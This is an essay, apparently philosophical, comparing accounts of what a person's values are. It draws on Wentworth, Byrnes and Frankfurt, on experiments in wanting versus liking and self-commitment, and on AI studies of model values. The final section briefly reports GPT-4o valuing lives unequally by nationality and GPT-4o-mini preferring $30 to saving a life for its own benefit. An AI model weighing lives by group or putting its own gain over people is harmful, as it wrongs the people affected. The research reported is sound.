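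The rewards a person gets around sports cars also come with speed and admiring neighbours, so her brain has to determine which of the three to credit. The result presumably depends on the distinctions she already draws. This gives some support to Aronowitz's (2024) argument in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that we can't fully identify someone's values with her representations of reward and expected value.

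Wentworth accepts that his model may be wrong about humans. He compares searching for human values to a farmer trying to make his newest hen third in the pecking order. If the hens peck one another in circles, there is no third place. Similarly, he thinks that if brains don't infer values from rewards in roughly the way he describes, it probably makes no sense to talk about human values as he uses the phrase. The model predicts that people will more often discover that they never really valued something than stop valuing it. He admits that this is hard to check by asking them, because most people don't keep track of the difference.

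Wentworth has also changed his description of where values are. The 2024 post describes them as something inside a person's mind. In the 2025 comments, he says that the mind contains only an estimate of them. The values themselves are what the brain projects as the source of its rewards, and there may be nothing in the world that matches the projection. This makes it harder to say what someone learns when she learns about her values. If the source is only a projection, a better estimate of her values can only mean one that accounts better for her rewards, because there is no real source for it to match.

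### Byrnes's two definitions

In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes proposed learning a person's values by asking her and writing down what she said. Her answers would be her values more or less by definition, unless she was trolling him. He thought this matched everyday usage and that the question was mostly about definitions.

Values in this sense tend to be flattering and may have little effect on conduct. Byrnes considers it quite normal for a man to list being a good friend among his values and still be a bad friend. But he would expect the man to feel bad about it, deny it, make excuses or avoid thinking about it. If the man did none of these things, Byrnes would conclude that he had been lying or confused when he listed his values, so even on this definition, people's statements don't fully settle what they value.

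In the 2025 comments, Byrnes says that a person values something if both it and the idea of herself doing it motivate her. This resembles Frankfurt's account of the unwilling addict, except that Byrnes asks whether a thought about oneself is attractive, which needn't involve a volition or a judgement.

Byrnes's explanation of sincere but idle promises suggests why the two definitions usually agree. When a smoker announces that he is going to quit, he is mainly deciding to say something, and he is thinking about how his listener will take it. His picture of himself as a non-smoker therefore influences what he says much more than the pleasure of the next cigarette does. An hour later, if he is thinking about the taste and smell, he may well smoke. People asked for their values thus tend to name things they like to see themselves doing, which is the second condition of the newer definition.

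The definitions can still give different answers. A woman who loves donuts, and likes that about herself, meets both conditions of the newer definition. But if someone asked for her values, she would probably mention her family and her work. A man who has said for years that he values opera, and feels guilty about never going, lists opera among his values. If no performance has ever attracted him, though, he doesn't value it under the newer definition.

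### The itch, the pillow, heroin and children

Byrnes's everyday example of something people desire without valuing is scratching an itchy nose. He would say yes if asked whether he desires to scratch it, but "not really" if asked whether he values scratching it. Presumably the thought of himself scratching doesn't appeal to him. Yet he argued that Wentworth's model must give scratching a positive score, because otherwise nobody would scratch.

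Wentworth suspected Byrnes of confusing values with immediate rewards. He thinks desires are mostly about rewards that are present or close, while values concern the sources of those rewards, sometimes a long way back. That would explain why values seem deeper and more long-term. Byrnes answered that desires can be long-term too, since someone can very much desire to be a father one day.

Wentworth disagreed about the nose. He said that a powerful AI running things according to human values should, all else equal, make sure an itchy nose gets scratched. He counts scratching as a value, though perhaps not a very important one, and he added that satisfying desires is itself a value. With that, he nearly concedes Pope and Turner's point, since every craving is a desire and so has some claim to satisfaction. Watson would deny that the mother's urge to drown her child has any such claim.

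Byrnes's example of a disowned desire is a man who struggles to get out of bed although he is going to be late for work. The feeling of his head on the pillow motivates him to stay, but the idea of himself lying in bed puts him off. Byrnes concludes that the man desires the softness of the pillow but doesn't value it.

Wentworth agrees that reasoning about oneself is a large part of having values, but he gives it a different role. If something has real value, a person should expect rewards from several sources, including the thing itself, the idea of herself doing it, and her friends' approval. When these rewards conflict, she has reason to suspect that some don't come from her values. The pleasure might be misleading her, or her friends might be encouraging something that isn't good for her.

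Byrnes and Wentworth differ more over self-image than over the itch. Under Byrnes's definition, something isn't a value if the person finds the image of themselves pursuing it unattractive. Wentworth treats that self-image as evidence about what the person values, and it can be wrong. Huck Finn is drawn to protect Jim, but he is ashamed to think of himself as someone who helps a slave escape. Byrnes's definition implies that Huck doesn't value Jim's freedom. On Wentworth's account, Huck could conclude that his shame comes from the town where he grew up, in which case it shows little about what he values. Most readers would find that the better conclusion, though Huck never reaches it himself.

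Byrnes and Wentworth both deny that heroin is a value for someone who wants to be free of it. Byrnes treats addiction as a standard case of a desire that a person doesn't want to have. Wentworth says the drug makes the reward signal inaccurate, so the pleasure isn't good evidence about the user's values. Their reasons would lead to different verdicts on Frankfurt's willing addict, who is glad to have his craving. On Byrnes's account he values the drug, because he meets both conditions, but Wentworth can say that he is mistaken about his own values.

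Wanting children is Byrnes's example of a desire that is also a value. Wentworth doesn't discuss it, but he would presumably agree in most cases. On his account, a woman values having children if that value best explains the rewards she gets when, for example, she plays with her niece or imagines a family of her own. She could also be wrong about whether she values having children, as people can be about careers and cities.

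### Removing a desire instead of satisfying it

Byrnes explained the contrast between the itch and the desire for children by asking what he would let an AI do. He would be content for it to prevent his nose from itching, but if he really wanted children, he would not accept the removal of that desire as a way to "solve" the problem.

This test doesn't simply measure how strong a desire is. Someone with an itchy rash may want to scratch far more than she wants to improve her Italian, yet she would be glad to lose the urge to scratch and might object to losing her interest in Italian. The test doesn't measure how pleasant a desire is either, since people can be attached to a painful longing.

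However, when the AI stops Byrnes's itch, it gives him what he wanted from scratching, whereas removing his wish for children doesn't give him children. In a parallel case, the AI would leave the itch and remove only his wish to relieve it, and he might well object to that. His answer about the nose is therefore compatible with Wentworth's view, if he places a little value on not having an itch.

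The test is more informative about the donut, because a pill that ended the woman's craving wouldn't give her a donut. In this case the test works like Watson's tranquilizer and gives the same result. Her willingness to take the pill is good evidence that she doesn't endorse the craving, but it can't show that only endorsed desires are values, a claim Pope and Turner deny.

People may also accept or refuse a removal for reasons that have little to do with what they value. A patient might refuse to lose his sensitivity to pain because it keeps him from burning himself, though he doesn't value pain. A woman who has learned that she can't have children might accept a treatment that ended her longing for them, partly because she can no longer hope to have them. It would be strange to conclude that she had never valued having children.

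### The late sleeper's conflict

The third commenter thought the man in bed had two conflicting values and endorsed one way of resolving the conflict. If the man found that someone had replaced his pillow with a wooden log, the idea of himself fixing this would motivate him. So by Byrnes's own definition, he seems to value a comfortable place for his head.

Byrnes replied by considering the man as he lies groaning in bed, when he will probably miss his train and have to walk to work in cold rain. Byrnes was confident that the man, if asked whether staying in bed accorded with his values, would say no. He argued that the man had long since resolved any conflict among his values in favour of getting up, yet was still lying down, so the conflict must be between his desires.

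Both of them can be right, because they are asking about different things. The man likes having a soft pillow and the thought of providing himself with one, but he doesn't like the thought of himself on that pillow at ten past eight on a working day. We have to describe the thing in question before we can apply Byrnes's definition, and the log changes the description.

The commenter also doubted that the man's answer would prove much, because people like to give answers others approve of, they sometimes deceive themselves, and most aren't good at introspection. This is a fair objection to treating what people say as decisive, but a weaker one to Byrnes's claim about usage, since even a self-deceived speaker can use the word "values" in its ordinary sense.

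Byrnes then pointed out that "I don't always act in accordance with my values" doesn't contradict itself, and that "I want to act in accordance with my values" isn't a tautology. The commenter interpreted the first sentence as meaning that the speaker doesn't always endorse how his value conflicts turn out, and the second as meaning that he wants them to turn out in the way he endorses.

The translations fit the man in bed, but not every case. Suppose someone who values courtesy forgets to thank her host because she is thinking about her journey home. She has failed to act in accordance with her values, but not necessarily because a rival value outweighed her courtesy. The ordinary sentence covers lapses of attention as well as temptation. A defender of the broad definition could say that her courtesy wasn't active, which shard theory allows for, but that explanation differs from the commenter's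 translation.

In a parallel thread, Wentworth changed his mind about how values relate to action. Byrnes argued that any theory of this kind needs an ingredient that scores an action highly if and only if people take it. Wentworth had thought that people's estimates of their values were this ingredient, but he noticed that people sometimes do things that are obviously against their values even at the time. If their estimates decided what they did, people wouldn't see the mismatch until later. He tentatively concluded that neither values nor estimates of them directly control what people do from moment to moment.

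This distinguishes Wentworth's view from Pope and Turner's, but it isn't an argument against theirs, because they never claimed that any single value controls behaviour. On their definition, the man's comfort and his job both influence him, and this morning comfort has the stronger influence. We can say that he is obviously acting against his values only if we have already decided that his love of comfort isn't one.

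### What an AI should do for them

Some of these disagreements would not change what an AI should do. Wentworth would have it scratch the nose, and Byrnes seems to accept either scratching or a cure. They disagree only about whether to call the benefit a value. The same is largely true of the late sleeper. If he asked an AI the night before to get him up, Byrnes and the third commenter could both tell it to be persistent. The commenter might add that it should look for a later train, since comfort matters too, but Byrnes could recommend the same thing to satisfy the man's desires.

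An AI system that simply tries to leave people with as few unsatisfied wants as possible may find it easier to end someone's wish for children than to help them adopt. Calling both the itch and the wish "values" doesn't show which one the system may remove and which it must leave alone. The system can find out by asking the person Byrnes's question. The removal test is therefore useful as a rule about consent, even though it is unreliable as a definition.

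It would also matter whether people can be wrong about their values. Suppose a woman says she wants children, but her AI assistant has noticed that she finds children dull and started talking about having them when her friends did. If her values are whatever she says they are, the assistant has nothing to correct. On Wentworth's account, the assistant may have a better estimate of her values than she does. Wentworth needn't conclude that it should act on that estimate, and he has less reason to if her values are only a projection. In that case, the assistant could claim to explain her rewards well, but not to know what she truly values.

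Another commenter gave a reason for still more caution. He suggested that when people say they thought they wanted something but turned out not to, they often hadn't yet worked out or decided whether they wanted it. Similarly, in Byrnes's account of moral reasoning, people come to like some ways of thinking more than others as they reflect. This changes how they reflect afterwards, so their conclusions may depend on the path they took. If the woman is still making up her mind, an assistant that told her what her true values were could influence the decision it claimed to predict.

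Byrnes raised a related problem that his own definition doesn't solve. The same option can appeal to someone or put her off depending on how she thinks of it. This happens in ordinary decisions about what to eat as well as in addiction, and he finds it unclear what an AI aligned with her values should then do. If her assistant mentions the smell of the donuts as she passes the shop, she may go in, and if it mentions her diet, she may walk on. Her self-image would favour the diet, but self-image may be a poor guide to her values, since Huck's favoured handing over Jim.

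## What experiments show about cravings and the people who have them

The woman outside the donut shop and Frankfurt's three addicts are invented, so the people who made them up could decide what they felt. Real cravings may be stranger. For example, most of the invented cases rest on the assumption that people crave things they would enjoy, which may not always be true.

### Wanting without liking

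Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, have argued since the 1990s that the brain produces the attraction of a reward separately from the pleasure of getting it. In their 1998 review, *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, they concluded that dopamine, a brain chemical, produces neither the pleasure of a reward nor the learning that lets an animal predict one. They proposed that dopamine gives rewards and their cues "incentive salience", which makes them hard to ignore and attractive to approach.

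They call this attraction "wanting", in quotation marks to distinguish it from the ordinary sense of the word, and they call the pleasure "liking". In a later paper, *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, they say that large and robust brain systems generate "wanting", while "liking" depends on smaller, more fragile ones that don't need dopamine. They think addiction is an excessive growth in "wanting". If so, a smoker could feel a stronger pull towards cigarettes every year without enjoying them more than before.

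"Wanting" is also a contextual pull. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* credits the psychologist Frederick Toates with proposing in the 1980s that a learned cue interacts with the state of the body. The sight of food strongly attracts a hungry animal but has much less effect on a full one.

### A cue for disgusting salt

The salt-starved rats that shard theorists find hard to explain come from this line of research. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained twelve rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever signalled that a tube would squirt salt water, about three times as salty as the sea, into the rat's mouth. A second lever signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against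 the opposite wall.

The experimenters then gave the rats injections that mimic salt deficiency, a state they had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any salt. The rats went straight to the salt lever the first time it came out, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They were no keener on the sugar lever than before and still ignored the third. Once their salt levels had recovered, the salt lever lost most of its attraction.

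The experiment shows that a pull can appear before the animal has had any experience that could have rewarded it. It isn't a clean case of wanting without liking, because over 80% of the rats also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws at the lever, as rats do when they taste something pleasant, and they showed the same signs of pleasure when later given the salt.

Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. In simplified form, the pull of a cue is

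V = r + log κ + γV′

Here *r* is the value the animal has learned for the cue, κ represents its current bodily state, and γV′ is the discounted value of what it expects next. Suppose *r* is −2 and we ignore the last term. When the body is in its usual state, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pull is −2 and the rat keeps away. If salt deficiency raises κ to 20, whose natural logarithm is about 3, the pull becomes +1 and the rat approaches, although it has learned nothing new. The change in κ must be specific to salt, because the rats' behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change.

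The sample of twelve rats is small, but the result fits earlier work. The paper that introduced the model describes experiments in which salt-deprived rats drank a bitter or sour liquid they had previously been given mixed with salt, even though they had never tasted salt while deprived.

The role of dopamine is less certain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region that Berridge's theory treats as central to "wanting", had no effect on rats' appetite for salt. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* offers a different model, in which the reward itself depends on how far the body is from its normal balance. That explains why salt becomes rewarding to taste, but the rats that approached the lever did so before they had tasted the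 salt.

The baby in Pope and Turner's example reaches for juice because she was rewarded with juice for reaching before. These rats had never been rewarded with salt for going near the lever. A shard theorist could point out that the rats had learned to approach levers in general by getting sugar, and Robinson and Berridge accept that this may have helped. But it doesn't explain why the rats ignored the third lever.

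A better reply is that the rats had learned what the lever predicted, and that an inborn mechanism makes predicted salt attractive to an animal short of salt. This reply keeps the learned world model but gives up the claim that the pull came from past reward. Like a new mother's pull towards her baby, the rats' pull still counts as a value under the broad definition but isn't a shard. Anyone who claims both that values are shards and that every contextual influence is a value has to explain this case.

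### Rats that return to a shock

In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) separated wanting from liking much more clearly. They put a light-sensitive protein into neurons in the central amygdala of about 20 rats, so that a laser could activate those neurons. The laser turned on whenever a rat came within 2 centimetres of an electrified rod. Control rats received the laser light but not the protein, so the light had no effect on them.

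The control rats touched the rod once or twice and then stayed away, and many kicked bedding over it, as rats do with threats. The other rats touched it about five times on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched at every shock and soon came back. When the experimenters put a block in the way, all five rats they tested climbed over it to reach the rod.

The rats didn't seem to be putting up with the shocks simply because they enjoyed the laser. To check, the experimenters let 19 rats switch on the laser by touching a metal spout, and only 4 did so often. The rats weren't attracted to a similar rod that triggered the laser without shocking them, either. When the laser was off, 7 of 8 rats touched the electrified rod less than half as often as the day before.

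Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment with more rats. The 26 rats with the same kind of stimulation received about 14 shocks a day, compared with fewer than two for the controls. Stimulating only neurons with the D1 dopamine receptor had the same effect in another 19 rats. This time more than half of the rats worked for the laser on its own. The others still received about 14 shocks a day, compared with about 17 for those that did. The difference was not statistically significant, but the groups were small, so the laser may have been part of the attraction for some rats. However, any of them could have had the laser without a shock by sitting close to the rod and not touching it, and none did. Both studies came from the same laboratory, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

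Pope and Turner's wording implies that a rat like this values the rod, since the laser and the rod together make the rat more likely to approach. A revealed preference theorist would say that the rat prefers the rod while the laser is working. Perry would probably disagree with both, because he tied value to liking and disliking, and the rat shows every sign of disliking the shock.

The rats wanted the rod, but that doesn't mean they wanted to be hurt. Warlow and colleagues note that the rats didn't throw themselves on it. They sniffed it closely and sometimes held back a paw, as if to avoid a shock, until their fascination brought them too near.

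The broad definition is useful for predicting what the rats will do, because we can't explain their behaviour without the pull. It is much less useful for deciding how to treat them. If the pull alone gave us some reason to help the rat reach the rod, we would have some reason to remove the block. Few people would accept that, and most would rather turn off the laser. A defender of the broad definition can reply that some values deserve no weight. That is consistent, but then showing that something is a value no longer gives us a reason to promote it.

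The results in rats don't support the narrow definition either, because that definition implies that rats don't value anything, even sugar. Stimulating the amygdala with a laser may also be a poor model of human craving. Warlow and colleagues suggest that natural activity in the same region might produce similar attractions in addiction or self-harm, but they didn't study people. The woman outside the donut shop would presumably enjoy the donut, so her craving resembles the rats' only slightly, if at all.

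### Snacks for now and snacks for next week

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, studied ordinary cravings in 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. They offered each person a free snack to be delivered in a week, chosen from apples, bananas, chocolate bars, crisps and coated nuts. People chose either just after lunch, when most would be full, or in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry, and delivery was set for one of those same two times. When the experimenters brought the snacks, they let everyone choose again.

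Each of the four groups had 50 people. The figures below are approximate, and the last column is calculated from the number of people who changed their minds.

| When choosing a week ahead | When the snack came | Unhealthy choice a week ahead | Unhealthy choice on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 55% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

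About 70 of the 99 people who had first chosen fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit.

A decision theorist can explain this without supposing that anyone's utilities changed. Read and van Leeuwen use a standard model in which a person gives extra weight to the present:

U = u₀ + β Σ δᵗuₜ

Here *u*₀ is the utility she gets now and *uₜ* is the utility she gets *t* periods later. The factor δ discounts steadily for delay, and β reduces the weight of everything that isn't immediate. In their example, fruit gives 25 in the period when she eats it and 200 in the next, while chocolate gives 100 in each. β is 0.5 and δ is 1. On the day, fruit is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and chocolate is worth 100 + 50 = 150, so she takes the chocolate. Before that day, both periods are in the future, so fruit is worth 112.5 and chocolate 100, and she plans to have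 fruit.

This model doesn't explain the effect of hunger at the time of the first choice. Among people who would get their snack just after lunch, 26% of those who chose when full asked for something unhealthy, compared with 44% of those who chose when hungry. Both groups were choosing for the same time of day a week later. Dividing outcomes more finely works less well here than it did for a donut eaten hungry and a donut eaten full, because it would be odd to care whether you were hungry when you chose next Tuesday's crisps.

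Read and van Leeuwen think that hungry people find it hard to imagine being full. If they are right, the hungry group had a false belief about what they would want after lunch, and their utilities may have been stable. The result may therefore not favour Pope and Turner, who say that values vary with context.

But even people who were hungry both times, or full both times, chose more unhealthy snacks on the day, so a failure of imagination can't explain why they switched. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. The snackers knew what they wanted, but expected more self-control from their future selves than they were willing to show in the present.

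A defender of the narrow definition might say that the first choice shows what people value, since they made it without a snack within reach. This fits Watson's idea that our values are what we would affirm in a cool moment, and it would explain why so few people switched to fruit. But hunger affected the first choice too, so people didn't make it in an entirely cool moment. The experimenters also didn't ask whether anyone disapproved of the second choice, and some people may have thought a free chocolate bar at half past four was a good idea.

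Later experiments support the general pattern. The Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry* describes an experiment in which some participants had fasted for ten hours and others had eaten within the previous two hours. Both groups then chose between a few chocolate bars now and more after a delay ranging from an hour to a year. Hunger also affected their decisions about things other than food, which is hard to explain by saying that food is worth more to hungry people. In a 2020 paper on home grocery deliveries, Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger found that many shoppers changed the orders they had made in advance.

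### Paying to have fewer choices

Paying to prevent a change of mind is better evidence of which choice a person stands by than the change itself, which doesn't settle the question. A man who is happy to act on whatever he wants tonight has no reason to pay to limit his options. If he does pay, he apparently expects a desire that he doesn't want to act on, or would rather not have to fight. Economists call this a demand for commitment.

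Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, studied 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in India for three weeks. To curb their own future drinking, most of them gave up substantial payments in exchange for a financial incentive to stay sober. This is good evidence that many people disown desires that strongly influence them, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does.

Schilbach also gave incentives to randomly chosen drivers to measure their effect. These drivers drank less during the day, but their total drinking didn't change, so many of them may have simply moved their drinking to the evening. If the drivers who paid for incentives wanted the same result, they disowned only drinking at work. A driver may then endorse his desire for alcohol at night but not at noon, so defenders of the narrow definition should expect endorsement to depend on context too.

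The incentives also raised the drivers' savings by 50%, although Schilbach found no evidence that the drivers worked or earned more. If they already wanted to save, staying sober during the day may have helped them do so. But the finding doesn't show that saving mattered more to them than drinking did.

People may also limit their options when they don't expect to give in. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, gave people a tedious task and tempted them with a story they could read while doing it. She asked whether they would rather have the story available, then randomly decided who got their choice, so some people who wanted the story removed had to work with it there. Between a quarter and a third of her subjects wanted to avoid the temptation even though they expected to resist it, and virtually all of those who faced it did resist.

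Gul and Pesendorfer's model predicts this, and Bernheim and Rangel's doesn't. But the result doesn't show that these subjects disowned their interest in the story. They may have liked being curious people and wanted to avoid the pull only for an hour, because they found it annoying to be curious during a boring task.

Demand for commitment can also have causes unrelated to either definition. A driver might want an excuse to refuse when his friends offer him a drink, which would protect him from them rather than from his own craving. Or he might want to impress the researchers. In a 2022 paper, Mariana Carrera and her colleagues reported a more basic problem with contracts they offered to gym members. About half of the people who accepted a contract to go to the gym more often also accepted one to go less often. It is hard to see how anyone could disown both going and staying at home, so many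 of these choices were probably confused or careless. Schilbach's drivers gave up real money, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation for most of them.

The absence of demand for commitment tells us even less. *Temptation and Self Control*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, notes little sign of such demand beyond schemes designed by behavioural economists and informal methods such as New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. People may decline commitment because they approve of their desires, because they have simpler methods, like crossing the road to avoid a donut shop, or because they don't see the problem coming. In the grocery study, about half the shoppers agreed to be bound by their advance orders, but those who changed their orders most were less likely to agree. So if we identified disowned desires by what people choose to bind themselves against, we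 would miss some of the people whose choices shift the most.

### When people say that someone values something

These experiments are about motives and give little evidence about how people use the word "value". Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder tested how people use it in *The Ordinary Concept of Valuing* (2009). In one version of their story, George lives in a racist society and believes he ought to favour his own race. But he feels guilty when he harms people of other races, and sometimes acts on this guilt in ways that promote equality. He wishes he could stop feeling this way. In the other version, George believes in racial equality but feels a pull towards discrimination that he wishes he didn't have.

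Under the broad definition, both Georges value what they feel drawn to, and under the narrow definition, neither does. The participants' answers fit neither definition, because they were more willing to say that the first George values equality than that the second values discrimination. Knobe and Roedder concluded that we are more willing to say someone values something if we think it is morally good.

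Later researchers have mostly argued about how to explain this. One critic ran a similar study of how people attribute desires and moral beliefs, and concluded that goodness is not part of the concept of valuing. He suspects a general bias in how we read other people's minds. On another view, we fill in the story differently depending on what George is drawn to. If he feels guilty about harming people, we assume he has other decent feelings that the story doesn't mention, and we take those as signs of what he really values. George Newman, Julian De Freitas and Knobe proposed in 2015 that people tend to think everyone has a good "true self", and found support for this using the materials from the earlier experiments.

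A related experiment suggests that the effect doesn't extend to every word for a motive. Participants more readily agreed that a woman loved a man if he was good than if he was bad, but his character made no significant difference to whether they said she felt lust. "Craving" may work like "lust" here. If so, people could agree that the woman outside the shop craves donuts but disagree about whether she values them, partly because they have different opinions of donuts.

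The first George is much like Huck Finn, who also wishes he could stop caring about someone his society has taught him to wrong. Most readers think that Huck values Jim's freedom, and this seemed to count against the narrow definition. Given Knobe and Roedder's result, defenders of that definition can now reply that perhaps we say Huck values Jim's freedom because we value it, in which case our reaction is weak evidence of what Huck values. Arpaly's claim that Huck deserves credit doesn't depend on the word "values", so the reply doesn't affect it. But if the reply is right, both sides should be careful about using verdicts like this one as evidence of a person's own values.

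### Whether disowned desires have a system of their own

If the motives people endorse and those they disown came from different parts of the mind, the narrow definition would mark a psychological boundary as well as a difference in attitude. In *How Is Willpower Possible?* (2014), the philosopher Chandra Sripada defends a divided-mind account of willpower that might seem to provide such a boundary.

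Sripada starts from a puzzle. Suppose that at the shop door the woman wants a donut more than anything else, and she resists by willpower. If people always do what they most want, she must have wanted to resist even more, so the donut wasn't what she most wanted. That seems to leave no role for willpower. Sripada's solution is that the mind has two sources of motivation, one emotional and one deliberative. Her strongest emotional desire can be for the donut while her judgement that she should go home moves her to suppress that desire.

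Two results give this some support. Stimulating a few neurons in rats' amygdalas created a powerful attraction without anything that looks like a judgement, and Toussaert's subjects felt tempted and kept working. But these results show only that pulls can arise without deliberation and that people can resist them. The emotional system could still produce many desires that people endorse.

A father's wish to comfort his daughter is as emotional as a craving, and he would be horrified to lose it. Warlow and colleagues found that rats pursuing sugar or cocaine and rats pursuing the shock rod showed increased activity in many of the same brain regions. If people are similar, the circuits that draw the woman to donuts also help draw her to her friends. In Huck's case, the division between deliberation and feeling gives the wrong result for anyone who thinks he values Jim's freedom, because his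 deliberation favours turning Jim in and his feelings favour protecting him. In his later work on moral responsibility, Sripada himself locates a person's deep self in what she cares about, not in her judgements.

Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned dieters' brains and reported in 2009 that activity in one region near the front reflected how much the dieters wanted a food. In those who showed self-control, this activity reflected the food's healthiness as well as its taste, and a second region seemed to adjust it. This suggests that the woman's diet and her craving compete within a shared system, though something outside it may influence the competition.

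In *The Atoms of Self-Control* (2021), Sripada argues that a craving affects action largely through a stream of brief pulses, such as a thought of the donut or a glance at the window, and that self-control consists of suppressing these one after another. This fits what Pope and Turner say about a craving bringing an option to mind. But people suppress such pulses whenever they get in the way, whether or not they approve of the desire behind them. A student in an exam may keep pushing away thoughts of her mother, who is in hospital, without disowning her concern.

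## What the choice of definition changes in building and testing AI agents

After the exam, the student can explain that she pushed away thoughts of her mother without disowning them. A language model, a system that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, can also describe its values when a researcher asks, but the same training shaped both its behaviour and that description. The researcher therefore has to decide whether to count what the model says, what it chooses, or whatever changes its output as its values. Recent studies define values differently, and several of their findings depend on the definition.

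### Values read off conversations

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied people's conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. They took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers relied more on interpretation than on facts. They then had a Claude model list the values Claude showed in each conversation, using short labels such as "healthy boundaries".

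"Values in the Wild" defines a value as a "normative consideration that appears to influence" how the AI answers a subjective question. Like Pope and Turner's definition, this mentions influence and doesn't require approval. But it covers less, because a normative consideration is about what is good, right or worth doing. A habit of picking whichever option comes first would be a value under Pope and Turner's definition but not under this one.

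The word "appears" also matters because each label is an interpretation of Claude's response. If a user complains that his job doesn't suit him and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency", but nobody tested whether Claude would have advised something else if it had cared less about agency. Human reviewers agreed with the labels 98.8% of the time, which suggests that the labels describe the conversations well but doesn't show that the labeled values caused the responses.

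The method produced 3,307 values. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9%, while three-quarters of the labels each appeared less than 0.04% of the time. Many were tied to particular tasks. For example, "healthy boundaries" came up unusually often in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. The most common values also varied least from task to task, and Huang and colleagues compare them to the trans-situational values in Schwartz's theory. Someone who applied Schwartz's definition strictly would probably count a few dozen labels at most as values and say that the rest describe how Claude applies those values.

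Huang and colleagues also counted users' values, but by a stricter rule. To protect privacy, they included only values that users stated outright, whereas for Claude they included values that its answers implied. They found an average of 4 values per conversation for Claude and 1.48 for users, and no user values in 54.9% of conversations. As they point out, the difference in method explains this gap. The counts therefore don't show that Claude brings more values to a conversation than people do.

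They also looked separately at the values Claude stated explicitly, which were mostly about ethics and knowledge, such as "harm prevention" and "intellectual honesty". Claude stated these values more often when it was resisting or redirecting a user. Someone who judged Claude only by these statements would therefore think it more high-minded than its everyday work suggests.

### One utility function for many answers

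In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the decision theorist's definition. They wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and usually repeated each question ten times.

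They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. If a kayak has an average utility of 1, a horse has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time. The researchers call the model's preferences coherent if one set of averages also predicts choices they didn't use for fitting.

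Larger models had more coherent preferences. The largest models' preferences were cyclic in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

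They then worked out exchange rates, which Winsberg thinks any account of values should provide. The best-known result is that OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Frontier LLM Race Sex Exchange Rates*, a forum post about a similar test of several models, reports that only one was roughly egalitarian across race and sex. The post also notes that Nostalgebraist, Olli and others have criticized the original paper.

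One critic reran part of the experiment with different wording. The model originally had to choose between, say, saving 600 people of one religion and saving 500 of another, without being told what would happen to the group it didn't choose. The critic added that this group would die. GPT-4o had treated one Japanese life as worth about 6.2 American lives, and with the new wording this fell to about 1.7. Its valuation of one atheist's life fell from 5.9 Christian lives to 1.4. The ranking of the groups stayed the same.

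The critic suspected that the models had interpreted the original question as being about which news they would rather hear. In one trial, GPT-4o-mini usually preferred receiving $30 to someone being saved from a terminal illness, and explained that the money would benefit it directly. Mazeika replied that when he tried the same prompt, the model always chose to save the life.

He also said that the researchers had meant to ask about news. They wanted to compare the states of the world that each outcome implied, and specifying who dies changes the states being compared. Decision theorists usually reply in this way, by attributing an apparent change of preference to a difference between outcomes. The reply is a fair defence of the utility function, but it weakens the claim about lives, because if the numbers measure how good a piece of news is, we can't infer from them whom the model would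 sacrifice.

Mazeika and colleagues had already tried other changes. They translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put the questions after long stretches of code, and the utilities hardly changed. But none of these changes made it clearer what the model would be giving up. Letting the models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one, and Mazeika accepted in the discussion that the models therefore don't have a single utility function. So the experiments found a real pattern in how models answer one kind of question, just as the woman outside the donut shop might choose consistently whenever she is at its door.

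### Comparing what models say with what they choose

*Utility Engineering* relies on what models say they prefer. Other researchers compare such statements with choices in more detailed situations. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows two terms from economics. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in answer to general questions, and its revealed preferences are the patterns in its decisions about concrete cases. In most of these studies, stated preferences are the closest thing to endorsement, although a model, like a person, can state a principle without endorsing it.

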